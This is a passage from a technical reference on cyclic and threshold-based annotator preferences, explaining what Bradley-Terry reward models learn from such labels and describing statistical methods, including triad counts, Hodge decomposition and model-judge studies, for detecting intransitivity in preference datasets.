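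The PluriHarms rate needs more caution because it comes from seven pairs of similar prompts, only three of which were equivalent. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a difference in scores could be justified. In the three equivalent pairs, 12.5% of ratings differed by 16 to 30 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, but gave 0 to another request for essentially the same thing.

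PRISM also contains 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference but had to answer, and 14 to preferences that people formed on the spot.

None of this shows intransitivity. The person who rated the greeting changed their score, but each time the score could still be ranked against their other scores. If such a person compared responses in pairs, their changing opinions could produce cycles, but random changes would not favour the direction that a threshold rule predicts.

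The annotator in the vaccine example has cyclic preferences but would pass any test of consistency, because they give the same answer every time they see a pair. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Such a filter would still keep every annotator who reliably applies a threshold rule.

### Cycles from model judges

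Developers increasingly use language models to compare answers, and models can easily judge every pair. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges had intransitive preferences on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. As a result, the ranking of the tested models depended on which one served as the baseline.

A model judge's choices can form cycles for reasons unrelated to thresholds. Such judges often favour the response shown first, and Petrov and colleagues add a term to their Bradley-Terry model to correct for this. Suppose a judge compares three equally good responses in pairs and always picks the first one shown. If the pairs appear as A then B, B then C, and C then A, its choices form a cycle. Showing each pair in both orders would expose this bias, because the judge would reverse every choice.

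Model judges may also decide close cases differently from people. On one pair of proofs, both human annotators recorded a tie, but the model judge chose one proof. Models do not necessarily rely on the same attributes as people, either. Yang and colleagues tested how well surface features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings predicted each judge's choices. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these features scored 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. A cycle in one of these models' choices is therefore not evidence that human annotators would form the same cycle.

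One dataset of cyclic preferences does not record anyone's cycles at all. The researchers who developed the General Preference Model, a reward model that can represent cycles, needed examples to test it on. They took responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored several responses to each prompt on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They then created cycles by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. The scores below are invented to show how this works:

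| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Response A beats response B on instruction following, B beats C on honesty, and C beats A on truthfulness. The three labels form a cycle, but no person made these choices, and no threshold determined which criterion applied to which pair. A judge who used any one of the criteria for all three pairs would have ranked the responses without a cycle.

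## What a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from threshold-rule labels

No one has measured how often annotators apply a threshold rule to language model answers, but we can work out what a reward model would learn if they did. When the labels contain cycles, training still produces a set of rewards, which are a compromise between the conflicting labels. The compromise depends on the threshold's size and on which pairs the annotator compared.

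### The fitting condition

Suppose for now that every response has its own adjustable score, which each label pushes up or down as described earlier. When A beats B, the push on A's score is 1 − P(A over B). When A loses to B, it is −P(A over B). Adding these up over all of A's comparisons gives:

total push on A = (number of wins for A) − (sum of P(A over opponent) over all of A's comparisons)

The score stops changing when the total push is zero. The fitted rewards therefore meet one condition for each response:

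predicted wins = observed wins

Fang and colleagues obtain the same equation by setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero. Zermelo's original method for fitting the model solves this equation by repeated substitution.

The condition depends on how many responses A beat, not on which ones. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fitted rewards therefore rank responses by their number of wins if an annotator labels every pair exactly once. To see why, add one half to A's predicted wins, as if A had also been compared with itself. The total is the sum of the logistic function of r(A) − r(k) over every response k, including A itself. The same formula applies to every response, and the sum increases with r(A), so a response with more wins has a higher reward.

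In a cyclic triad, each response wins once, so all three get the same reward. A reward model trained on the three vaccine explanations would predict 50% for every pair, just as it would after many labels chosen by coin toss. However, Xiao and colleagues also show that a response that beats all the others still gets the highest reward, even if the rest form cycles.

The training loss also depends on the labels only through each response's number of wins. The loss on a pair is log(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) minus the winner's score. The first term is the same whichever response wins. The winners' scores add up, over the whole dataset, to the sum over responses of each one's score times its number of wins.

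Reversing all three labels in a cyclic triad doesn't change how many comparisons each response wins, so the fitted rewards and the loss stay the same. The direction of the cycles therefore has no effect on what the model learns, even though it is the best evidence that the cycles come from a threshold rule rather than from guessing.

### Five responses and ten labels

In an example constructed for this report, responses a, b, c, d and e rise in equal steps on the first attribute and fall on the second. An annotator labels each of the ten pairs once, without mistakes, and ignores one-step differences on the first attribute. The annotator therefore prefers the response that is higher on the second attribute when two responses are neighbours, and the one that is higher on the first attribute in every other pair.

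| Response | Beats | Wins | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | 1 | −1.01 |
| b | c | 1 | −1.01 |
| c | a, d | 2 | 0 |
| d | a, b, e | 3 | 1.01 |
| e | a, b, c | 3 | 1.01 |

For response a, the model gives win probabilities of 0.500 against b, 0.267 against c, and 0.117 against each of d and e. These add up to a's one win, apart from rounding, as the condition requires.

The next table compares the model's predictions with the labels:

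| Pairs | Winner according to the annotator | Probability the model gives to that label | Loss per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and d, a and e, b and d, b and e | Higher on the first attribute | 88% | 0.12 |
| a and c, c and e | Higher on the first attribute | 73% | 0.31 |
| a and b, d and e | Lower on the first attribute | 50% | 0.69 |
| b and c, c and d | Lower on the first attribute | 27% | 1.32 |

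The model gets six pairs right and two wrong, and gives 50% on the other two. Its mean loss is 0.515, compared with 0.693 for predicting 50% every time. Ranking a just above b and d just above e would get eight pairs right, the most any ranking can get with these labels. The fitted model ties a with b and d with e because the two items in each pair have the same number of wins.

The training loss would not alert a developer to the problem. The loss depends only on wins, and predicted wins equal observed wins, so 0.515 is exactly the expected mean loss if the model's probabilities were correct. The annotator would appear to judge quality on a single scale with some noise, even though they would make the same choice every time they saw the same pair.

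Changing the threshold changes which attribute the reward follows:

| Threshold | Wins for a, b, c, d, e | Fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one step | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Rise from a to e, growing apart without limit |
| One step | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | −1.01, −1.01, 0, 1.01, 1.01 |
| Two steps | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | All equal |
| Three steps | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 1.01, 1.01, 0, −1.01, −1.01 |
| Four steps or more | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | Fall from a to e, growing apart without limit |

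With a threshold of two steps, the model learns no preference among these responses, although the labels are perfectly consistent. Each response wins two of its four comparisons, so all the rewards are equal and the loss is 0.693 per comparison. Having the annotator repeat all ten comparisons any number of times would not change this.

The rewards grow without limit in the top and bottom rows because one response wins all four of its comparisons. Its predicted wins can approach four but never reach it, so each training step widens the gaps between rewards. Fang and colleagues give the general rule, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. The fitted scores are finite only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group beats an item in the other. In the middle three rows, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, d beats e, and e beats a. This cycle includes all five responses,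 so it meets Ford's condition and keeps the rewards finite.

### The choice of pairs

So far the annotator has compared every pair. Suppose instead that the developer collects labels only for neighbouring pairs, with the threshold back at one step. The second attribute then decides all four labels: a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats e.

These labels contain no cycle, and a reward that falls from a to e can fit them arbitrarily closely. The rewards keep moving apart as training continues, unless the developer adds a penalty on large scores. If training stops when each gap has reached 1, the model gives every label a probability of 73%, and it gives a over e a probability of 98% because the four gaps add up. The model is therefore most confident about a and e, the pair on which it is most clearly wrong, since the annotator would choose e every time.

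Labelling only the pairs at least two steps apart has the opposite effect. The first attribute decides all six of these pairs, so a reward that rises from a to e fits all their labels, but it gets every pair of neighbours wrong.

Most datasets would contain a mixture. The table shows the result for just a, b and c, which form a cyclic triad. It varies how often the annotator compares neighbours, relative to a and c:

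| Labels per neighbouring pair, for each label on a and c | Fitted rewards for a, b, c | Predicted chance of a over c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.42, 0, 0.42 | 30% |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.53, 0, −0.53 | 74% |
| 10 | 2.21, 0, −2.21 | 99% |

The annotator follows the same rule in every row and never chooses a over c. The rows differ only in their mix of comparisons, which determines whether the model ranks a first or last.

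Xing (2026) proves a general version of this result in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. When the choice rates are all fairly close to 50%, training approximately amounts to a least-squares fit of the reward gaps to the log odds of the choices, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If one set of rewards can match all the log odds exactly, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the fitted rewards depend on how often the developer sampled each pair. Xiao and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Noothigattu and colleagues with an early example, in which unequal numbers of comparisons led the fitted scores to contradict a ranking that majorities supported on every pair.

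Real reward models score all responses with the same function instead of fitting a separate score for each one. Fang and colleagues note that this shared function is the only connection between comparisons on different prompts. The last layer of the network computes the score as a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract from a response. The fitting condition therefore applies to each feature instead of each response. For example, if length is a feature, the total length of the chosen responses must equal the total that the model's probabilities predict.

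The choice of pairs matters just as much here. Suppose a to e now stand for five kinds of response that occur across many prompts, and the reward must be a constant k times the number of steps up the first attribute. If all ten kinds of pair are equally common, the best fit is k = 0.60, and the model prefers the response that is better on the first attribute in every pair. As neighbours become more common, k falls. It reaches zero when they make up 8/11 (about 73%) of the comparisons, with the rest spread evenly over the other six kinds of pair. Beyond that point, k is negative, and the model always prefers the response that is worse on the first attribute, which is the one the annotator cares about most.

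### Two responses from the same model

Developers often produce a pair by sampling two responses from the language model they are training. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) analyses this setup on the usual assumption that annotators make more random mistakes when two responses are close in value. In one example, annotators label about 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling either the spread of the responses' values or the annotators' sensitivity to differences raises this to about 78%.

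Under a threshold rule, labels on similar responses consistently reflect a different attribute, so collecting more of them only teaches the model that attribute more precisely. This is a more serious problem than random noise, which more labels would average out.

The size of the effect depends on how the spread of the responses compares with the threshold. Suppose values on the first attribute are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the annotator ignores differences of up to t. Two independent responses differ by at most t with probability 2Φ(t/(s√2)) − 1, and in those cases the second attribute determines the label. This happens for 52% of labels if s equals t, and for 84% if the two responses come from a single model and s is only half of t.

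NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong et al., 2023) used one 43-billion-parameter model to write four responses to each prompt. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024), always took the two responses to a prompt from different sources, including several generations of models and some human writers. A greater variety of sources should make more pairs differ by more than an annotator's threshold, although NVIDIA's stated purpose was to make the responses more diverse.

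A threshold rule could also help explain why reward models favour long or well-formatted answers. Both HelpSteer papers warn that a model trained on plain preferences may come to treat length as a sign of quality, but neither mentions thresholds, so the link is this reference's inference. If annotators put correctness first and turn to length or formatting when two answers seem equally correct, training on such pairs would mostly teach the model to reward length or formatting. The model would then reward these features even when one answer is clearly wrong, where the annotators would have ignored them.

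A simpler explanation is that people give length some weight in every comparison. The small study of lawyers discussed earlier fits this explanation better than it fits a threshold rule.

### A reward model trained on threshold labels

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately generated labels with a threshold rule and trained on them. Their method, HERON, is meant for tasks with several automatic measures of success, where a person can say which measures matter most but would struggle to give each one a numerical weight.

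HERON compares outcomes by applying the threshold rule to the measures in order of importance, and it discards a pair if no difference is large enough. Bukharin and colleagues set each threshold to one standard deviation of the measure in the collected data. They train a reward model on the labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, or they use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so it has the same difficulty with cycles.

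For language models, they used the HelpSteer dataset, in which annotators had rated each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The order of priority was correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, with DPO on the resulting labels. Three reward models and Claude 3 Sonnet then compared its answers with those of a version that had only learned to imitate HelpSteer's responses. The two alternatives used reinforcement learning with a weighted sum of the ratings as the reward:

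| Training method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| HERON labels with DPO | 64.6% |
| Weighted sum, weights falling with priority | 57.1% |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 56.1% |

At first sight, this suggests that cycles do little harm in practice. But Bukharin and colleagues do not count cycles or mention them, and the HelpSteer ratings show that there cannot have been any. The table gives the standard deviation of each rating and its correlation with helpfulness, for both HelpSteer and its successor:

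| Rating | Standard deviation, HelpSteer | Standard deviation, HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Helpfulness | 0.98 | 1.27 | | |
| Coherence | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

HelpSteer's five ratings are whole numbers with standard deviations below 1, so a difference of even one point exceeds the threshold. HERON therefore moves to the next rating only after an exact tie, as it would with a threshold of zero, and the labels cannot form a cycle.

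A single score can reproduce these labels perfectly if it weights correctness by 625, helpfulness by 125, coherence by 25, complexity by 5 and verbosity by 1. Because no rating exceeds 4, a one-point lead on any quality outweighs any combined deficit on the lower-priority ones. A weighted sum can therefore express the same priorities as HERON, so the higher win rate must come from something else. The weights in the two alternatives may have been poorly chosen, or DPO may have worked better than the reinforcement learning method. The experiment changed both the labels and the training method, so it cannot separate these explanations.

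A response with a higher correctness rating usually has a higher helpfulness rating too, which is another reason to expect few conflicts between HERON's first two ratings. Because a threshold cycle requires attributes that conflict, this correlation could explain good results with larger thresholds, but it isn't needed to explain the absence of cycles in the main experiment. The correlation also makes it less likely that the order of priority was responsible for the gain, because many different orders and weightings would produce much the same labels.

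Bukharin and colleagues report that thresholds from zero to two standard deviations work well, though they do not tie this finding to the language task. On HelpSteer, a threshold of two standard deviations would ignore one-point differences but count two-point ones, so it would allow cycles. Correctness varies more in HelpSteer2, so even a threshold of one standard deviation would allow cycles there. Training on labels made with these thresholds and counting the conflicts would test whether cycles matter.

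HERON's traffic light experiment comes closer to such a test. It ranked six measures, including queue length, waiting time and the number of cars that got through. Each level of the ranking decided about the same share of comparisons, so the thresholds often left the decision to less important measures. Controllers trained with the resulting reward model scored better than those trained on weighted sums, including the sum that Bukharin and colleagues used for scoring. A reward model can therefore learn something useful from threshold labels. But long queues and long waits tend to occur together, so cycles may have been rare here too.

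### Uneven attention

A single score can also fail when people have consistent values but notice some differences more easily than others. Xing models this by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log odds of A over B = default + attention × (true value of A − true value of B)

Attention can be zero or positive and can vary from pair to pair. The default covers anything that influences the choice regardless of true value, such as the order of presentation. Xing proposes this formula as a simplified description and does not fully derive it from a theory of how people allocate attention.

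A Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score, so it can reproduce the choice rates exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. This generalizes the earlier rule that odds multiply along a chain. The condition holds if there are no defaults and attention is the same for every pair, because the differences in value cancel out around the loop, but it usually fails if attention varies.

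Xing gives an example in which the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. People pay ten times as much attention to the difference between B and C as to the difference between A and C. With one choice of scale, the choice rates are:

| Comparison | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|
| A over B | 60% |
| A over C | 60% |
| B over C | 88% |

The majority label is correct for every pair, and A beats both B and C, but the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. When every pair has the same number of labels, the fitting condition makes the ranking depend on the sum of each response's win rates, which is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 for A and 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28 for B. The fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks higher because it beats C in 88% of labels, whereas A does so in only 60%, since people rarely notice A's advantage over C.

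A threshold rule resembles an extreme case of this model. The annotator ignores the first attribute when the difference is small and uses the second as a default. A majority cycle requires this default. Without it, attention can weaken or remove a preference but never reverse it, so every majority either favours the better response or is evenly split. Uneven attention alone is therefore enough to rule out an exact score but not to produce a majority cycle, whereas a threshold rule with a second attribute can do both.

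A 50% choice rate may mean that two responses are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that people miss. A reward model treats the responses as equally good in both cases. Xing proves that choice rates alone cannot distinguish value, attention and defaults, however many labels there are.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena. Removing ties and pairs of chatbots with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Xing then split the log odds into the part that one score per chatbot can explain and a cyclic remainder. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total squared log odds, weighted by number of votes. In votes simulated from a Bradley-Terry model, chance alone produced an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and the share reached 4.2% in less than 1% of simulations.

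This is evidence against a single score for each chatbot, but it doesn't specifically support uneven attention, and it supports a threshold rule even less. Xing acknowledges that pooling the votes could by itself produce a cyclic part. The result also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The cyclic part makes little practical difference. After a correction for chance, the best single score loses only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, whereas a fair coin toss carries one bit. That figure reflects chatbots' average performance over many prompts, so the loss could be much larger or smaller for individual answers to the same prompt.

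## Detecting threshold cycles in a preference dataset

The training loss does not reveal a threshold rule, so a developer who suspects one has to examine the labels. The simplest measure requires one label per pair, while the more informative ones require graded or repeated labels.

### Counting cyclic triads

In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring a judge's consistency by counting cyclic triads. A shortcut makes it unnecessary to inspect every triad. In a transitive triad, exactly one response beats both of the others, whereas in a cyclic triad none does. A response with w wins beats w(w−1)/2 pairs of other responses, so adding up this figure for all the responses gives the number of transitive triads. For n responses, the count is therefore, as Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, set out:

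cyclic triads = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − sum of w(w−1)/2

In the earlier example, responses a to e rise in equal steps on the first attribute and fall on the second. With a threshold of one step, they win 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 comparisons. The sum is 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, which leaves three cyclic triads out of ten. With a threshold of two steps, every response wins twice, the sum is 5, and five triads are cyclic.

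Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency compares the count with the largest possible one:

coefficient = 1 − (cyclic triads / maximum number of cyclic triads)

The maximum for five responses is five, so the coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 at one step and 0 at two steps. This annotator would give the same ten labels every time, even though a coefficient of 0 suggests a very unreliable judge. For this reason, Pokharel and colleagues treat consistency within a set of labels and stability between sets as separate properties. When they had three language models prioritise homeless households and emergency patients, Llama had the highest coefficient, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next.

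A raw count of cycles can also mislead because it depends on where the contradictions fall. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who prefers larger numbers among the integers from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 would create one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 would create 100, one for each number in between. A careless click on a very unequal pair can therefore add far more cycles than one on a close pair.

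The same thing happens in the five-response example. Thresholds of one step and three steps both give three cyclic triads. At three steps, reversing the label on the pair a and e removes all of them, but at one step, removing them takes two reversals.

A significance test is also inconclusive. R Documentation's *circular {eba}* describes a function that computes the coefficient and tests the number of cyclic triads against random choice. Of the 1,024 possible sets of labels on five responses, 53% have at least three cyclic triads, so the test would not distinguish the annotator with a one-step threshold from someone guessing. With more responses, the test can easily rule out guessing, but that does not show that the judge's preferences are transitive. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) shows how to construct a confidence interval for the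 coefficient. The interval is more useful than the test for comparing datasets, but it does not identify the cause of the cycles either.

A developer can estimate the share of triads that are cyclic without labelling every pair. If the developer chooses pairs at random, the share among fully labelled triads is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triads, as Pokharel and colleagues show. But a triad needs labels on all three of its pairs, so labelling half the pairs completes only about one triad in eight, and labelling a tenth completes about one in a thousand.

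### Splitting labels into transitive and cyclic components

The Hodge decomposition measures how much of a set of comparisons one score per response can explain. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) compute it by least squares. They assign each comparison a number for the strength of the preference, then find the scores whose differences best fit those numbers. The fitted differences are the transitive component, and the remainder is the cyclic component. The squared sizes of the two components add up to the squared size of the original set of numbers.

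For single labels, the number is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. If every pair has one label, the best score for a response is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of responses. With a one-step threshold, the scores for a to e are −0.4, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.4:

| Pairs | Difference in scores | Square | Total for these pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and d, a and e, b and d, b and e | 0.8 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
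| a and c, b and c, c and d, c and e | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| a and b, d and e | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared score differences add up to 3.2, and the squares of the ten labels add up to 10. Scores therefore explain 32% of the total, and the cyclic component makes up the other 68%. With a two-step threshold, every response has two wins and two losses, so all the scores are zero and explain none of the total.

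These percentages need a benchmark, because even perfectly transitive labels do not reach 100%. If e beats everything, d beats everything but e, and so on, the scores are −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and they explain 80%. The scores cannot match every label because narrow and wide wins are both coded as +1, while score differences add up along a chain.

When each pair has only one label, the decomposition adds no information beyond the triad count. If the number of responses, n, is also odd, the explained share equals the coefficient of consistency times 2(n+1)/(3n), a factor of 0.8 for five responses.

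The decomposition becomes more useful when annotators label each pair many times, because the developer can then use the log odds of the choice rates, which equal differences in scores under a Bradley-Terry model. By this reference's calculation, with equal weight on each pair, one score per gamble explains only 2% of the squared log odds for the participant in Tversky's gamble experiment whose choice rates appear earlier. The cyclic component makes up the other 98%, compared with 4.2% in Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena.

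The decomposition can also find cycles when too many pairs are missing to form a triad. Suppose the annotator with a one-step threshold labels only the pairs a-b, b-c, c-d, d-e and a-e. No triad is complete, so the triad count is zero. But the labels form a loop in which a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, d beats e and e beats a, and no set of scores can explain any part of this loop. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of inconsistency harmonic, to distinguish it from inconsistency within triads.

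No method can detect threshold cycles if the compared pairs contain no loop. Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their test has nothing to detect when the pairs form a tree, meaning that they connect the items without closing a loop. Some set of scores then fits the average result on every pair perfectly. This happens when a dataset has two responses per prompt, and also when a developer compares only neighbouring responses.

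Where loops exist, the test adds up the squared gaps between the average result on each pair and the difference in fitted scores, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. In the paper's simulations with a fixed number of items, it detected cyclic structure much more often than a test based on counting triads. It is designed mainly for graded results, such as a margin of victory. Annotators' ratings on a scale from "much better" to "much worse" are closer to this format than plain choices are.

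### Finding which cycles are present

A developer may also want to know which responses are involved. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, a paper they revised in July 2026, propose a method for this. It starts from the same decomposition and looks for the smallest set of three-item cycles that can account for the cyclic component:

1. Estimate the cyclic component of each pair.
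2. Mark the pairs on which it differs significantly from zero, after correcting for the number of tests.
3. Add the triads whose three pairs all have marks to the model, and test whether the model now fits.
4. If it does not, add triads with two marked pairs, and then those with one.
5. Remove triads that turn out to be unnecessary.

In simulations with 20 items and 30 comparisons per pair, this procedure nearly always selected a model of the right size. When the data contained two separate cycles, its average squared error was 0.72, compared with 6.63 for a model with only scores and 6.35 for a model that estimated every pair separately.

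Singh and Davidov also applied the procedure to the 2022–23 season of the English Premier League, using the difference in expected goals as the result of each match. A model with only one score per team fitted poorly, and the procedure selected three cycles. In one of them, Aston Villa tended to outplay Brighton, Brighton outplayed West Ham, and West Ham outplayed Aston Villa. But the choice of cycles is uncertain because each pair of teams played only two matches. A standard alternative method selected no cycles.

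The method suits data with a few isolated cycles, which a threshold rule does not produce. In the five-response example with a one-step threshold, the cyclic triads (a, b, c), (b, c, d) and (c, d, e) overlap, and the cyclic component is nonzero on all ten pairs. With enough data, the method would mark every pair, so the marks could not narrow down the candidates. Singh and Davidov's guarantee of finding the right triads requires that any two of them share at most one item, but neighbouring triads here share two.

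A cyclic component also does not imply that anyone's preferences form a cycle. The earlier choice rates of 90%, 90% and 70% have a cyclic component, but the order of the three items is clear. In general, according to Singh and Davidov, items lack a consistent order only when the cyclic component is large enough relative to the transitive one.

Plain choices need a different estimation method, which Singh and Davidov leave for future work. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) applies the same split to win–loss data but leaves out ties.

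### Repeated choices by seven language models

Language models can easily supply the repeated choices that human datasets rarely contain. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, September 2026) tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life.

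Each task had 50 items, and the models had to choose one option from each of the 1,225 possible pairs. Chawla and colleagues asked about each pair several times, using four wordings of the prompt and both orders of the options, which they labelled with random letters.

The test measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by average win rate. For every triad A, B and C in that order, they calculated how far A's win rate over C fell below the larger of A's win rate over B and B's win rate over C. For example, if A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and A beats C 40% of the time, the shortfall is 30 percentage points. The shortfall is zero if there is no violation.

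Random error produces some shortfalls even when the judge has a single ranking. To estimate how many, Chawla and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts each choice rate from the gap between two items' average win rates. The curve can have any shape that never falls as the gap grows, so the test does not assume a Bradley-Terry model. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve and compared the average shortfall in these with that in the real data.

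The table shows the excess over the simulated average, in percentage points. Each figure is the median of eight separate tests, one for each combination of wording and order, so neither can have caused the excess:

| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2.4 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
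| Gemma 3 12B | 2.8 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.8 | 9.2 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.7 | 8.6 | 0.02 | Not reported |

All the excesses were statistically significant, although Qwen 3.6's on city populations was negligible. Some of the underlying violations were full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

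The test's one weak point is that it approximates gaps in scores with gaps in average win rates. Chawla and colleagues justify this approximation for items whose scores lie close together, but it may be less accurate when a model's choices are nearly always the same.

Chawla and colleagues attribute the violations to a mixture of rankings. In their model, a language model has up to five sets of scores and draws one set at random for each choice. It then either tosses a coin or follows a Bradley-Terry model with those scores. To test this, they hid all the choices on a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single set of scores, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

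However, the mixture cannot be the whole explanation. In eight of the 27 combinations in the table, the fitted mixture had effectively one component. One of these was OLMo 3 on half-lives, where the excess was 7.7 points. A single set of scores with random coin tosses always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so something else must have caused those violations.

Chawla and colleagues mention choices based on several attributes as a possible cause of intransitivity, but did not test a threshold rule. The moral dilemmas would suit such a rule because the people in them differ in age, sex, profession and whether they are crossing legally. However, the excess of violations in the city population comparisons shows that similar violations can arise when only one attribute is relevant. DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be inconsistent about particular cities. One component of its mixture ranked Denver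 among the three largest of the 50 cities, while the most common component ranked it 41st.

Human choices appear only in the mixture analysis, and only for the moral dilemmas. Choices in the largest component (59% of the weight) mostly spared children and pregnant women. Those in the second (26%) favoured high-status people who were obeying the law, and the third (15%) had no clear interpretation. The choices came from many visitors to a website, so the components may reflect only disagreement between people, and they do not show whether any one person's preferences were cyclic.

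### Telling a threshold rule from its rivals

A threshold rule makes more specific predictions than either random error or a mixture of rankings. The predictions below are for responses that rise in steps on the first attribute and fall on the second:

| | Error around one ranking | Mixture of rankings | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of cycles | Both directions, about equally often | May favour either direction | Mostly the predicted direction |
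| Effect of a wider gap on the first attribute | The same response wins, more reliably | No particular pattern | The choice switches to the response that is better on the first attribute |
| Many repeats by one annotator | The majority choices settle into a ranking | A majority cycle may remain, but the triangle inequality holds | The cycle remains and may violate the triangle inequality |

Cycles in the predicted direction are good evidence against random error but not against a mixture of transitive rankings. If an annotator picks one of Condorcet's three rankings at random for each choice, each preference in the cycle appears two thirds of the time. If each pair is labeled once, the three labels form that cycle 30% of the time and the reverse cycle only 4% of the time.

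Noise whose distribution differs between items can also produce a majority cycle, as in the earlier example of three stimuli. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that scores with independent noise can produce such a cycle only if the noise distributions differ. But the triangle inequality still holds whenever each choice compares momentary impressions of the items, because those impressions form a ranking. A clear violation would therefore rule out both this explanation and the mixture.

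The effect of gap size is the most distinctive prediction, because an experimenter can manipulate it. Widening the gaps far enough should remove the cycle and leave a ranking by the first attribute, and narrowing them far enough should leave a ranking by the second. The additive difference model can predict the same changes, so this test cannot distinguish it from a strict threshold.

A threshold cycle has to appear within a single annotator's labels. If half the annotators rank by correctness and half by clarity, pooling their labels can hide both rankings. Repeating questions, as in the true-and-error model, lets us check whether a person's cycles persist.

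### A study that could test the rule

A suitable study would adapt Tversky's design to written answers. For each prompt, the researchers would write five answers, from a to e, with four, three, two, one and no planted errors. The errors should be similarly serious, and the answers with more errors should be easier to read. Annotators would compare them as follows:

1. In a pilot, a separate group judges correctness alone and clarity alone, to check that both change in roughly even steps. Neighbouring answers should be about two just noticeable differences apart in correctness, a spacing that gave clear cycles in the earlier calculation.
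2. In a first session, each annotator makes overall choices between answers with different gaps in correctness. The researchers use these to estimate the annotator's threshold and choose a spacing that puts neighbours within it and answers two steps apart beyond it.
3. In later sessions, the annotator chooses between all ten pairs many times, in random order and with the answers' positions varied. The annotator also judges a second set with steps twice as wide, which should produce no cycles.
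4. Unrelated comparisons separate the repeats, as in Tversky's experiment.

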